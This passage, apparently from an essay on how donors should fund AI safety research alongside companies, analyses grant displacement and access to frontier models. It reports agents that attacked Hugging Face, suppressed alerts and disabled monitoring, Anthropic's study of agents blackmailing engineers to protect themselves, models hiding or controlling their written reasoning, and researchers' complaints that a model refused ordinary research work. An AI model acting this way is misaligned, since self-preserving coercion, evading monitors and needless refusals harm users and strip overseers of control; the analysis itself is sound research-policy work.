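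Experts estimated that the compute for the investigation alone cost between $4 million and $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also accepted a 20% increase in compute for parts of training to support its new safeguards, which include AI models that monitor other models. It quarantined the model mainly responsible, delayed some of its largest training runs, brought forward alignment training and set stricter alignment requirements for every stage of a model's life.

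Some of this spending would probably have come even without the break-in, only later. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it said the incident had made the work more urgent. It was also preparing to release Astra, a more capable model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI slowed that release in early August because of the model's hacking abilities and said Astra had played no part in the break-in.

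The incident also brought legal costs. On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for misleading and endangering the public. The state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI company has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

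California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total depends on what a court counts as a violation. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If each incident were one violation, the penalty would be about $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If each misled customer were one, a million customers would make it $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged practices, and seeks court orders that could force the company to change how it tests models. The orders may matter more than the penalty, because OpenAI could not satisfy them just by paying.

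All this raises the private return on research that prevents such failures, especially monitoring and containment, but it may lower the return on research that exposes them. Bonta used OpenAI's own publications against it, including an October report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. Two months before the lawsuit, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* had introduced a voluntary system for disclosing misaligned behaviour, with six initial reports. A company that expects government lawyers to read its papers has more reason to fix faults and less reason to write about them. But withholding information is also risky, as Bonta also complains that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents.

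### When companies withdraw or stop publishing

A company can stop supporting research that is as useful as ever, because it compares that research with everything else it could do with the same chips and staff. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's disbanded Superalignment team, wrote when he left in May 2024 that the team had struggled to get compute and that safety had come second to products. Research on supervising systems smarter than people presumably earned OpenAI no less in 2024 than a year earlier, but it had to compete for chips with a chatbot that millions of people were using. Company politics probably mattered too, since the other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023.

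Safety commitments can weaken in the same way. In February 2026, Axios notes, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. Six months later OpenAI was delaying Astra. Neither decision was about a research budget, but a donor who predicted the companies' behaviour from either one would have been wrong about the other.

A company may also continue the research but stop publishing it. Safety research can also make models more capable, and Delaney and colleagues point out that a company that shares such results may lose ground to competitors. OpenAI's 2022 paper on human feedback, for example, explained in detail how the company recruited people to compare answers and what it asked them to do. A year later, its technical report on GPT-4 confirmed that the company had used human feedback but withheld details of its training method, citing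 competition as well as safety.

Secrecy of this kind complicates displacement, because a grant that duplicates a company's work may still provide mostly new benefits. Outside researchers and rival companies can't use the company's results, so a grant that produces a public version gives them something they would not have had. Under the division rule, though, the donor should stay away because the company is already paying for the work.

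Secrecy also delays donors in learning that anything has changed. Nolan (2026) observes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. If a company has had 80 incidents and outsiders know of 27, the company may see a reason to enter a field months before a donor does.

### What a change costs the donor

Suppose a donor commits $4 million a year for three years to a subject that no company works on. At the end of each year companies may enter with probability h. Once they enter they stay, and they do everything the grant pays for. The first year is then certain to be free of duplication. The second is free with probability 1 − h. The third is free with probability (1 − h)², because companies must have stayed out twice. The expected number of years without duplication is

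1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)²

At h = 0.1, this is 2.71 years, or $10.8 million of unduplicated work from a $12 million grant. At h = 0.5, it is 1.75 years, or $7 million.

The 2024 forecast gives a very rough estimate of h. Companies entered two of three supposedly neglected subjects within two years. If the chance of entry over two years is two thirds, then (1 − h)² is one third and h is about 0.42. At that rate, the grant would buy about 1.9 unduplicated years, worth $7.6 million. Three subjects are a tiny sample, and this value of h is probably too high for any single project, because companies can enter a broad subject without working on most of its questions.

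This loss matters, but neglected subjects still compare well with popular ones. At h = 0.5, companies duplicate $5 million of the $12 million, so displacement over the whole grant is a little over 40%. Even if companies were certain to enter after one year, the donor would have added $4 million of work. The same $12 million spent on research with 90% displacement would add $1.2 million. The popular subject would be the better choice only if the donor were wrong about the present as well as the future, perhaps because a company was already doing the neglected work in secret.

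The model can also help funders decide how long a grant should be. Extending the grant from three years to five costs another $8 million. The two extra years add $5.5 million of unduplicated work at h = 0.1, but only $750,000 at h = 0.5. Long grants therefore suit subjects such as the theorem about supervision, where it is hard to think of anything that would soon lead companies to fund the work.

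### Whether duplicated work is wasted

The calculation assigns no value to a duplicated year, which is too low. If a donor's team solves a problem two years before a company would have, everyone has the solution two years earlier. That can be worth a lot if dangerous systems arrive during those two years, but little if they arrive ten years later. Early work can also shape later research, because a company entering a field will often start from the published methods.

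Research on human feedback shows both the appeal of this reply and a problem with it. The 2017 work gave later researchers a practical way to train language models, and those models became safer to talk to, but it also helped create the product that set off a commercial race. Someone who thinks the race was harmful can partly blame the early work. A defender might answer that companies would soon have found a similar method anyway, but then the early work also deserves less credit for the benefits.

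Another reply is that companies may enter because of what outsiders found. Suppose the first year's results persuade a company to spend $10 million a year on the subject for the next two years. The formula counts the donor's remaining $8 million as duplicated, even though the donor's first $4 million led the company to spend $20 million. A donor who aims to draw companies in would want a high h and would try to raise it.

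This does happen, as it did with OpenAI's work on model organisms. But the three big changes described here give the reply little support. The 2017 paper came largely from OpenAI and DeepMind, investors came to interpretability after companies had published heavily on it, and OpenAI changed its view of its own agents only after a break-in. Donors are also poor judges of whether they drew companies in, because that is a flattering explanation for a grant that companies have made redundant. The explanation would be more convincing if the company built on the funded results and had no other obvious reason to start.

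Even where outside results persuaded a company, the $20 million may not all be new safety spending. By the commercial equilibrium argument, the company may pay for the new subject by cutting another safety project. The donor would then have changed which safety research the company does, which is worth something if the new subject is better, but much less than $20 million.

### Reviewing grants each year

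The donor could also avoid most of the waste by reviewing the grant every year and stopping when companies enter. With perfect information and no notice period, it would never pay for a year of work that companies were already doing. At h = 0.5, it would spend $7 million on average and keep $5 million for something else.

But researchers can't work on those terms. A doctoral student needs several years of funding, and a good engineer will hesitate to leave a secure job for one that may end within the year. Suppose the donor instead gives a year's notice. If companies enter after the first year, the donor still pays for the second but not the third. Expected duplication falls from 2h + h(1 − h) years to h + h(1 − h) years, which saves h years of funding.

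| Chance of entry each year (h) | Unduplicated work | Duplicated, fixed three-year grant | Duplicated, with a year's notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $10.8 million | $1.2 million | $0.8 million |
| 0.3 | $8.8 million | $3.2 million | $2.0 million |
| 0.5 | $7.0 million | $5.0 million | $3.0 million |

The review saves $2 million at h = 0.5 but only $400,000 at h = 0.1, which may not be worth the anxiety it causes the staff. The donor also has to notice the entry promptly, which is difficult when companies don't publish. If the donor takes a year to find out and another year to wind the grant down, the review saves nothing in a three-year grant.

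Moving the team to a new question would usually be better than dismissing it. When companies began to study teams of agents that work for one owner, they left open most of what happens when agents with different owners meet. Researchers who knew the first problem could take up the second with little retraining. A donor can allow for this by funding people to work on a subject and letting them change questions when a company takes up theirs, instead of tying the money to results agreed three years earlier. This works less well where companies take over the whole subject, or where nobody has much idea how to answer the remaining questions.

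### Why the swings may repeat

In the model so far, companies enter once and stay. According to the argument from public alarm, made in September 2026, two months after the break-in, they will probably come and go. They would put more effort into safety after visible failures and less once those became rare, and the private return on preventing such failures would rise and fall with that effort.

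Delay and overreaction can make a company's effort swing up and down. Suppose a company would have ten embarrassing failures a year if it made no effort, each unit of effort prevents one, and it can tolerate four. Its effort would eventually settle at six units. But suppose it sets next year's effort by adding 1.5 units for every failure above four this year, or subtracting 1.5 for every failure below four. If it starts with two units, it has eight failures and raises effort to eight. Failures then drop to two, and it cuts effort to five. In the following years effort goes to 6.5 and then 5.75. If it adjusted by only half a unit per failure, effort would go from two to four to five and approach six without overshooting.

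The swings in this example die down on their own. In practice, AI systems keep getting more capable, so effort that was enough last year may leave many more failures uncaught this year. Each large advance could start the swings again.

OpenAI's experience before the break-in is consistent with this delay. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. A security tool raised an alert on June 27, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On July 5, the company opened a security incident after an outage, and repairs accidentally wiped the message board. The leaders of the response didn't realize that agents had been using it to communicate, and OpenAI then restarted the tests. The risk existed throughout, but the large response came only after the agents had attacked another company.

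There is much less evidence for the other half of the cycle, in which spending falls as alarm fades. Only a few months have passed since July, and lawsuits and investigations have kept OpenAI's attention on the subject. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team during a period without a comparable incident, but competition for compute and a dispute among the company's leaders explain that at least as well as fading alarm does. Some of the new effort may also be hard to reverse. If California wins a court order, OpenAI will have to obey it even if failures become rare, and the company is unlikely to remove monitoring systems that already work. Spending might then rise in steps and fall only part of the way back.

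If companies leave as well as enter, a grant wastes less than the simple formula predicts. If companies that have entered leave with probability 0.3 each year, and h stays at 0.5, the third year is free of duplication with probability 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4, up from 0.25. The expected number of years without duplication rises from 1.75 to 1.9. Over a long period, no company is at work in 0.3 / (0.5 + 0.3) of the years, or three in eight.

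A donor who closes a team whenever companies enter has nobody to cover the years after they leave. With h at 0.5, a gap between companies lasts two years on average. If a donor needs two years to recruit and train a new team, that team will typically be ready just as the companies return. It can be cheaper to keep a small group going while companies do the same work, despite some displacement, so that someone still knows the subject when the companies lose interest. The case for this is stronger where training takes a long time, as in mathematics, than where a competent programmer can learn the work in a few months.

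Dividing work by private return therefore requires donors to forecast companies' incentives as well as judge their current ones, and the forecasts will often be wrong. Donors can tolerate many errors in subjects that companies are unlikely to enter soon, or where researchers can easily move to a neighbouring question. They have less room for error in subjects close to current products or recent incidents, where a company may go from indifference to heavy spending within weeks.

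## Which neglected problems need a frontier model

A donor can infer from a low private return that no company is likely to pay for a piece of research, but not who is able to do it. Suppose a donor wants to know when, during training, a company's newest model learned to hide its mistakes, and the company has no plans to find out. Under the division rule, the donor should fund this research. A university could use the grant to hire people and rent chips, but the copies of the model from each stage of training are on the company's servers, and the grant wouldn't give the university access to them.

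Only some neglected work needs access to a frontier model. The table here repeats the earlier one on private return and need for access, with examples from recent research.

| | Needs a company's own frontier model | Possible without one |
|---|---|---|
| High private return | Stopping a company's newest agents from blackmailing users | Building interpretability tools that a startup can sell |
| Low private return | Finding out whether each new generation of models will be harder to monitor than the last | Finding out whether training on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model malicious in general |

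The objection applies only to the contested lower left cell. How much it weakens the rule depends on how much research belongs in that cell, which is hard to judge while "access" covers several things.

### Six kinds of access

| Access | What a researcher can do | A question that needs at least this |
|---|---|---|
| Sending questions | Put prompts to the model and collect its replies, by the thousand if necessary | Does a team of agents behave worse than a single agent? |
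| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples, often through a service that keeps the model on the company's servers | Does training on insecure code change how the model answers other questions? |
| Reading internal states | See, and sometimes change, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text | Which internal feature makes the model malicious? |
| Holding the weights | Keep a copy of the model's parameters, run it anywhere and alter any part | How easily could a thief remove the model's safety training? |
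| Comparing checkpoints | Examine copies saved at different points in training | When did a bad habit first appear? |
| Seeing records of internal use | Read logs of what the model did inside the company | Do the company's own agents evade its monitoring? |

Someone who holds the weights can also query the model, fine-tune it and read its internal states, but the weights don't come with checkpoints or records. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) sorts investigations of AI incidents by what the investigator can obtain. It gives the example of a business that runs another company's model and has the logs and prompts but not the weights, whereas someone who downloads an open-weight model has the weights but no logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise treats access to source code, training data and internal test results as separate from access to the model.

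Depth of access is also separate from model quality. Researchers can get very deep access to open-weight models, which are less capable than the best models, or shallow access to a model close to the best through a paid interface. A problem belongs in the contested cell only if it needs deep access to a frontier model or concerns models or records that one company keeps to itself.

### The access researchers had in 2023

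Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, tried to match each kind of safety research to the least access it needs. They interviewed 12 researchers and recorded how the research teams for 66 papers published since 2020 had accessed the models they studied.

| Kind of research | Own organisation's model | Paid interface | Open model | Mixture |
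|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Evaluations | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Robustness | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 32 | 6 | 22 | 6 |

The alignment row covers only part of alignment research, namely work that makes a model more honest, more helpful or less toxic. Almost three quarters of those papers involved fine-tuning. Evaluations needed the least access, because researchers can test much of a model's behaviour by sending it questions, though some abilities appear only after fine-tuning. Robustness research often needed fine-tuning too, as well as information on how a small change to each parameter would alter the model's errors. Interpretability needed the most access, because its researchers have to read internal states and also change them, for example by setting part of a model to zero to see what stops working.

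Yet limited access to frontier models hurt interpretability researchers less than this suggests. Their methods were too immature for the largest models, so most of them worked on toy models with no commercial value, some with a single layer. The research required very deep access to these models, which a university can get by building them itself.

Seven of the interviewees, all mainly in academia, said that access determined which projects they took on. One described work on variable binding, in which a researcher tells a model that x and y stand for certain words and checks whether it keeps track of them. GPT-4 did this fairly easily, but the open models of the time struggled, so it seemed doubtful whether researchers should search them for the mechanism behind something they could barely do.

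Missing information also caused problems. Bucknall and Trager cite a researcher who published an explanation of a model's behaviour that assumed its developer had trained it on human feedback. Several credible sources then said that it hadn't, and the explanation no longer held. Later schemes cover information as well as use of the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), for example, defines three levels of access to fit the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and each level sets what a tester may do with the model and how much information the tester gets about it.

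The count of 32 papers on an organisation's own models overstates how much research needed those models. Bucknall and Trager began with papers from AI companies and two smaller safety organisations, then added papers that cited them, so their sample leans towards company work. Company researchers also use company models because they are readily available. But the count omits projects that academics dropped for lack of access, which biases it in the opposite direction.

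### Studying a model and using one

A researcher may also want a frontier model to do research work, such as writing code, checking arguments or searching for proofs. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, focuses mainly on this use and argues that outsiders should have the same models as company staff. It quotes a forecast for February 2029 in which the best internal model makes software research 84 times as fast, while a model six months older makes it 3.3 times as fast. Someone with only the older model would then work at about a twenty-fifth of the speed. The post predicts a smaller gap in practice, because outsiders will concentrate on work that AI speeds up less than software research.

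A commenter on the post points out that studying a model requires different things from using it for labour. Researchers studying a model have much more need to fine-tune it, see its internal states, and write the first words of its reply to see how it continues. Those using it for labour can do without all of these, but they need the newest model, permission to use it heavily, and few refusals.

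The distinction matters to a donor because it is easier to buy the use of a frontier model as an assistant than to buy access to its checkpoints. If a company sells its best model to the public, a grant can cover the cost. The theorem about supervision stays in the right-hand column even if the company doesn't sell the model, since a mathematician with a worse assistant may take longer but can still find the proof. The same is true of most of the theoretical work that the Alignment Project funds. But a researcher who needs to study a checkpoint must have access to it, and even the best assistant can't replace that access.

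### What outside researchers found by fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment, the discovery that OpenAI's "toxic persona" paper built on, is the best recent example of important work done with modest access. Jan Betley and other outside researchers reported it in early 2025. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The training data contained nothing about ethics or people. Afterwards, the model's answers included claims that AI should enslave humans and dangerous advice to people who had asked about something else. On a set of selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

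The team also trained a model on similar code in conversations where the user asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as a computer security class. That model did not become misaligned, so the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself. Several open-weight models showed the same effect. Once OpenAI had decided to offer the service, this work required no more than the access in the second row of the table.

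OpenAI's follow-up, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, shows what a company can add. Its researchers had a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training. Training it on wrong answers made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version, which suggests that emergent misalignment is not just a failure of safety training. They also used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever scores well. When they rewarded a reasoning model for bad advice, it became misaligned too, even though a score contains far less information than a written example.

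To find the cause, they trained a tool on part of GPT-4o's original training data to break the model's internal states into 2.1 million features. They picked out 1,000 features that had become more active after fine-tuning, tested the effect of strengthening each one, and ended with ten that strongly controlled misalignment, including the "toxic persona". An outside researcher could not have done this to GPT-4o.

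But an outsider can study much the same question using a different model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal states before and after fine-tuning. They found that a model's states on reading a test question, before any bad training, could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines three models trained on bad advice about medicine, finance and sports. Each model answered 168 unrelated prompts eight times, and 27% to 35% of the answers were misaligned. The researchers also tested held-out pairs of fixed answers, one misaligned and one good. For each model, fine-tuning had made the misaligned answer more likely relative to the good one in nine of ten pairs.

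Work like this requires access to a model's internal states, or at least to the probabilities it assigns to each word, but it doesn't require the most capable model. Emergent misalignment seems to be a general property of language models, so what researchers learn from one model has a fair chance of applying to others. Anyone who wanted to know whether GPT-4o in particular had a toxic persona would still have to ask OpenAI.

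### Two studies that depended on a company's models

Anthropic's work on blackmail depended much more on its own models. In the company's fictional dilemmas, an AI agent can protect itself or its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22% of cases, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to stop it.

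They first tried the obvious remedy, training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing in very similar dilemmas, but the rate fell only to 15%. When they changed the examples so that the AI also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of that data brought it to about 1%. They then tried quite different examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. These worked just as well with a twenty-eighth of the text, and the model trained on them also did best on a broader audit of misbehaviour. The quality of the answers was crucial. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the rate was 19%.

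Other experiments used documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. In one, a large set of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers also put four versions of a smaller Claude model through further reinforcement learning and checked that the improvement lasted.

An outside researcher could have written the advice conversations and tried them on an open-weight model. But Kutasov and colleagues wanted to know why Claude had resorted to blackmail. Its training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the behaviour might have spread from training on other tasks, or the safety training might have had a gap. They settled on the gap, because nearly all of Claude's safety training at the time was ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. An outsider wouldn't have known that, and couldn't have put the remedy into later Claude models,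 as Anthropic did from Opus 4.5 onwards. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other companies may get different results because so much depends on Anthropic's methods and models.

This study belongs in the upper left cell. Anthropic sells agents, and customers will not hire one that might blackmail them.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) is closer to the contested cell. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before answering, and companies read it to catch misbehaviour. Reading it is less useful if the model can solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning, or can control what that reasoning reveals. The study examined how both abilities change with a model's initial training, its design, reinforcement learning and the use of text written by other models.

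Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at reasoning silently, and some design changes also improved silent reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could make models better at controlling their written reasoning. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for how easily people can monitor a model, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. This is awkward for OpenAI because its safety case relies partly on such monitoring. To reach this conclusion, OpenAI needed models from several stages of training, including early versions that customers never see.

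Outsiders can study parts of the question. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tests whether three kinds of training make a model's written reasoning easier to monitor, comparing each trained model with its starting checkpoint on twelve tasks. The models are small open-weight ones with 4 to 24 billion parameters. Arav Dhoot, working on a fellowship project, traced how a model's habit of following hints, and of hiding that it had done so, develops over the course of training. He could do this because OLMo-3 is one of the few models whose developers publish checkpoints. Even OpenAI used two families of open-weight models in March 2026, when it wanted to know whether larger models control their reasoning better. (They did, somewhat.)

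Still, these substitutes have limits. In March OpenAI reported that models lost control over their reasoning as they received more training after the initial stage. In November it reported that reinforcement learning, part of that later training, can increase control. The two findings may concern different kinds of training, but only someone with the right checkpoints can test this. And studying a small open-weight model can't establish how well the next frontier model reasons silently.

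Outsiders sometimes need only a few figures from AI companies, rather than access to their models. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models which predict text better can do more without written reasoning, and asks every AI company to publish its figures for both, as OpenAI has. Anyone could then check whether the pattern holds across companies.

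### A reply from 2023

In 2023, one grantmaker answered the objection about access, arguing that people who raised it tended to treat the influence of outside research as zero. Companies read what outsiders publish and can easily adopt some of it, especially tests. Outside research also informs governments and the public. Outsiders can study large models through paid interfaces or work for companies as consultants. Some later join a company and take their ideas with them. Many questions, particularly in interpretability, need only small models.

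Emergent misalignment fits this reply closely. Outside researchers discovered it using a paid service, and within months OpenAI extended the work and proposed using the model features linked to it as an early warning of misbehaviour.

The 2026 studies fit less well. Small models could have helped Anthropic choose a remedy, but they could not have revealed what was missing from Claude's training. In research on monitoring, much of the influence has run from OpenAI to outside researchers. In April, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) released code and most of the datasets OpenAI uses to test whether people can monitor a model's reasoning. Researchers who move between organisations also carry knowledge in both directions, and one author of the November study had left OpenAI by the time it appeared. When a researcher whose training a donor funded joins a company,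 the company saves some of the cost of training, so part of the grant displaces the company's own spending.

The reply shows that outside research is worth funding, which is compatible with the objection. Most of the reply's points defend work in the right-hand column, which doesn't need a frontier model. The 2023 argument includes the concession that research on supervising very capable systems is harder without very capable models. The reply applies to the contested cell, neglected work that does need a frontier model, only where companies give outsiders access through a fine-tuning service or a consulting contract.

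### How large the contested cell is

Bucknall and Trager's counts allow a rough estimate for 2023. Of the 66 papers, 32 (48%) used a model that the researchers' own organisation had built. Fourteen of those were on interpretability, and researchers elsewhere could probably have written them, since interpretability work mostly used small models. Of the other 18 (27%), 11 made models more helpful, honest or inoffensive, which companies have a commercial reason to do. That leaves 7 papers, or 11% of the total.

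This figure could be too high, since some of the seven may have used a company's model only for convenience. It could also be too low, because some of the interpretability work did involve large models and the count excludes projects that people abandoned for lack of access. Between a tenth and a quarter seems a reasonable guess for 2023, but the field has changed so much since then that the figure is a poor guide to the present.

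More recently, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect three subjects, none of which falls entirely within the contested cell. Safety by design mostly needs no frontier model, because it looks for alternatives to the present kind. Researchers can build many model organisms by fine-tuning open-weight models, and they can study teams of agents by querying models that anyone can buy access to. Each subject could still contain questions that belong in the contested cell, such as why hundreds of OpenAI's agents began to cooperate during a test on the company's own machines. But a donor would usually be wrong to reject a whole subject for lack of access to frontier models.

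The remaining questions are mostly about particular models: how a company's training produced a certain behaviour, whether a trend will continue in the next generation, and what the company's agents do when only the company can observe them. The company has some reason to answer these questions because they concern its own product. Problems that need access to a frontier model therefore tend to offer a private return, so the contested category, problems that need access but offer little return, is smaller than it would be if the two were independent.

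Companies already do some of this work without charitable money. OpenAI's November study is one example. Another is the investigation OpenAI ran after discovering that it had accidentally graded some models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to the grader. Only the company's training records could have revealed this mistake. OpenAI concluded that the effect on monitoring was probably small. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have caused.

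A donor who had offered to pay for either project would probably have replaced almost all of OpenAI's own spending. But companies don't do all the work that outsiders need, even on a subject they care about. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes four measurements that would let outsiders track whether people can still monitor models' reasoning. They cover whether the reasoning reads naturally, whether it reflects what the model did, how often a monitor catches misbehaviour, and how much it helps to read the reasoning. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them discloses all four. A company can learn what it needs about its own models without sharing the data outsiders would need to compare them with a rival's, and a donor can't fund that comparison unless all three companies provide the data.

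## Whether outside researchers can get the access they need

If outside researchers can't study a company's models, donors could pay for access as part of the grant and still divide alignment work by private return. This works only where money can buy that access.

Cleo Nardo's *Model access for third-parties* (posted July 1, 2026) lists five reasons why company staff may have better models than outsiders do. The table keeps Nardo's order, from most to least serious.

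| Cause | What happens | Can a donor's money remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-release | The company never sells its best model, or gives it only to chosen partners | No |
| Delay | Staff use a model for weeks or months before anyone else | No |
| Safeguards | The public version refuses requests that the internal version would answer | No, the company has to grant an exemption |
| Cost | Heavy use is too expensive, or the company caps it | Yes for the price, no for the cap |
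| Limits on fine-tuning | Outsiders can't train the model for their own purposes | Only if the company sells that service |

The order suits people who want to use a model as a research assistant, but for people who want to study the model itself, limits on fine-tuning belong near the top. Delay often matters less to them, because a model that arrives three months late will still give the same answers.

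Nardo thinks philanthropy could probably pay for access if companies sold their best models to outsiders without a markup. Nardo also suggests that donors who expect to spend heavily on computing could invest in it now as a hedge against rising prices. The companies' own help has been modest. Anthropic's programme for outside safety researchers offered $1,000 in credits, sometimes more (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research*, 2025), and a $10 million grant could fund ten thousand awards of $1,000.

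### What a three-month delay costs

Nardo uses a forecast of how much AI will speed up software research to show why delay may become more serious. The middle columns give the speed of this research with AI as a multiple of its speed without AI.

| Date in the forecast | Best internal model | Model three months older | Model six months older | Insiders' lead after a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
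| June 2028 | 2.8× | 2× | 1.5× | 1.4 times |
| February 2029 | 84× | 9× | 3.3× | 9 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700× | 84× | 9× | 20 times |

In the forecast, the speed-up from AI takes less and less time to double, so a three-month delay leaves outsiders working at a shrinking fraction of insiders' speed. If the speed-up always took three months to double, that fraction would stay at half. In June 2028 an outside group could make up the difference by hiring 40% more people, but by February 2029 it would need nine times as many, which is more than the field has. Outsiders could instead join a company or switch to work that AI speeds up less, and *Third-party model access* (Nardo, 2026) raises both options.

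These numbers come from a model, and Nardo marks the two June 2028 figures for older models as uncertain. Nardo also expects the table to overstate the gap for outsiders, who do less software research.

The correction could be large. Suppose AI speeds up four fifths of a researcher's work and leaves the rest, such as waiting for people to answer questions, at its old speed. The whole job goes 4.8 times as fast with a model that speeds up the four fifths by 84 times, and 3.5 times as fast with one that speeds it up by 9 times. A ninefold gap between the models then makes insiders just under 40% faster overall.

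An outsider who gets a model on release day may be too late to catch it before it does harm. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems scheme against their developers, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the Hugging Face break-in came from models much earlier in development than the finished version that outsiders usually test. It also notes that a misaligned model could try to corrupt its successor while the company is still the model's only user.

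### The withdrawals and refusals of 2026

Anthropic announced the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. According to an October account of these events in the legal publication Lawfare, OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

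The episode shows that a company can't guarantee access even when it wants to sell, though nineteen days matter little to a three-year grant. No donor could have paid to get around the order. Even a safety nonprofit with excellent security might not have qualified for access at first, because Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations whose software is so widely used that a successful attack could be catastrophic.

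Nardo thought there was perhaps a 10% chance that this would be the last generation of models that almost anyone could buy. A commenter objected that companies need to sell better models to keep their revenue growing. The commenter has been right so far. Google, for example, released Gemini 4 Neon in November. Another commenter warned that outsiders may now need government approval to use a company's unreleased models, which would be a new requirement.

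Nardo had not heard safety researchers complain about refusals and did not expect safeguards to contribute much to the gap. Several people replied to the post with complaints. One said that safeguards against hacking had become a huge problem for AI control research, and that Fable refused a broader range of work. A researcher at Forethought, which studies strategic questions about advanced AI, had used Fable for about five days to review documents and think through arguments, and said it blocked requests fairly often. The researcher suspected that filters meant for biology caused some of the refusals.

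One commenter found Fable unusable for anything that involved a model's initial training, even with toy models, but later suspected that an old conversation had triggered the block. This commenter had also stopped using Fable for such work because they feared it might do a bad job without any indication, even when it did not refuse. Another had less trouble and worked on several small models for about two million tokens (the word fragments that models process) without a refusal. These anecdotes come from the first days after the model's return, so they can't show how often research was blocked, but they do show that paying for a model doesn't ensure that a researcher can use it.

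Exemptions exist, though few people get them. One commenter, citing a public statement by METR, said that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, could test OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards before its release. Another commenter said Apollo Research had no such exemption from Fable's restrictions on AI research. Someone at METR added that always having to work under those restrictions would badly hurt METR's ability to measure how well AI does AI research.

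### Assessors inside OpenAI

Since the summer, a few organisations have obtained much deeper access. Even before then, the companies participating in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had shared their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning and a good deal of private information. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, and on September 12 OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised "employee-like access".

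OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16. It names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave. Their access goes well beyond a paid interface. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and METR can sample checkpoints from it and read the records of misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. A university could not buy these kinds of access with a grant.

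Outside researchers still have much less access than employees do. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

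The four arrangements also serve different purposes. Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Under the division rule, OpenAI should pay for it. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond the costs of computing, equipment and a temporary workspace, so it needs other money to pay its staff. A grant would suit this purpose because an assessor paid by OpenAI would be less credible.

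### When the supplier is also the subject

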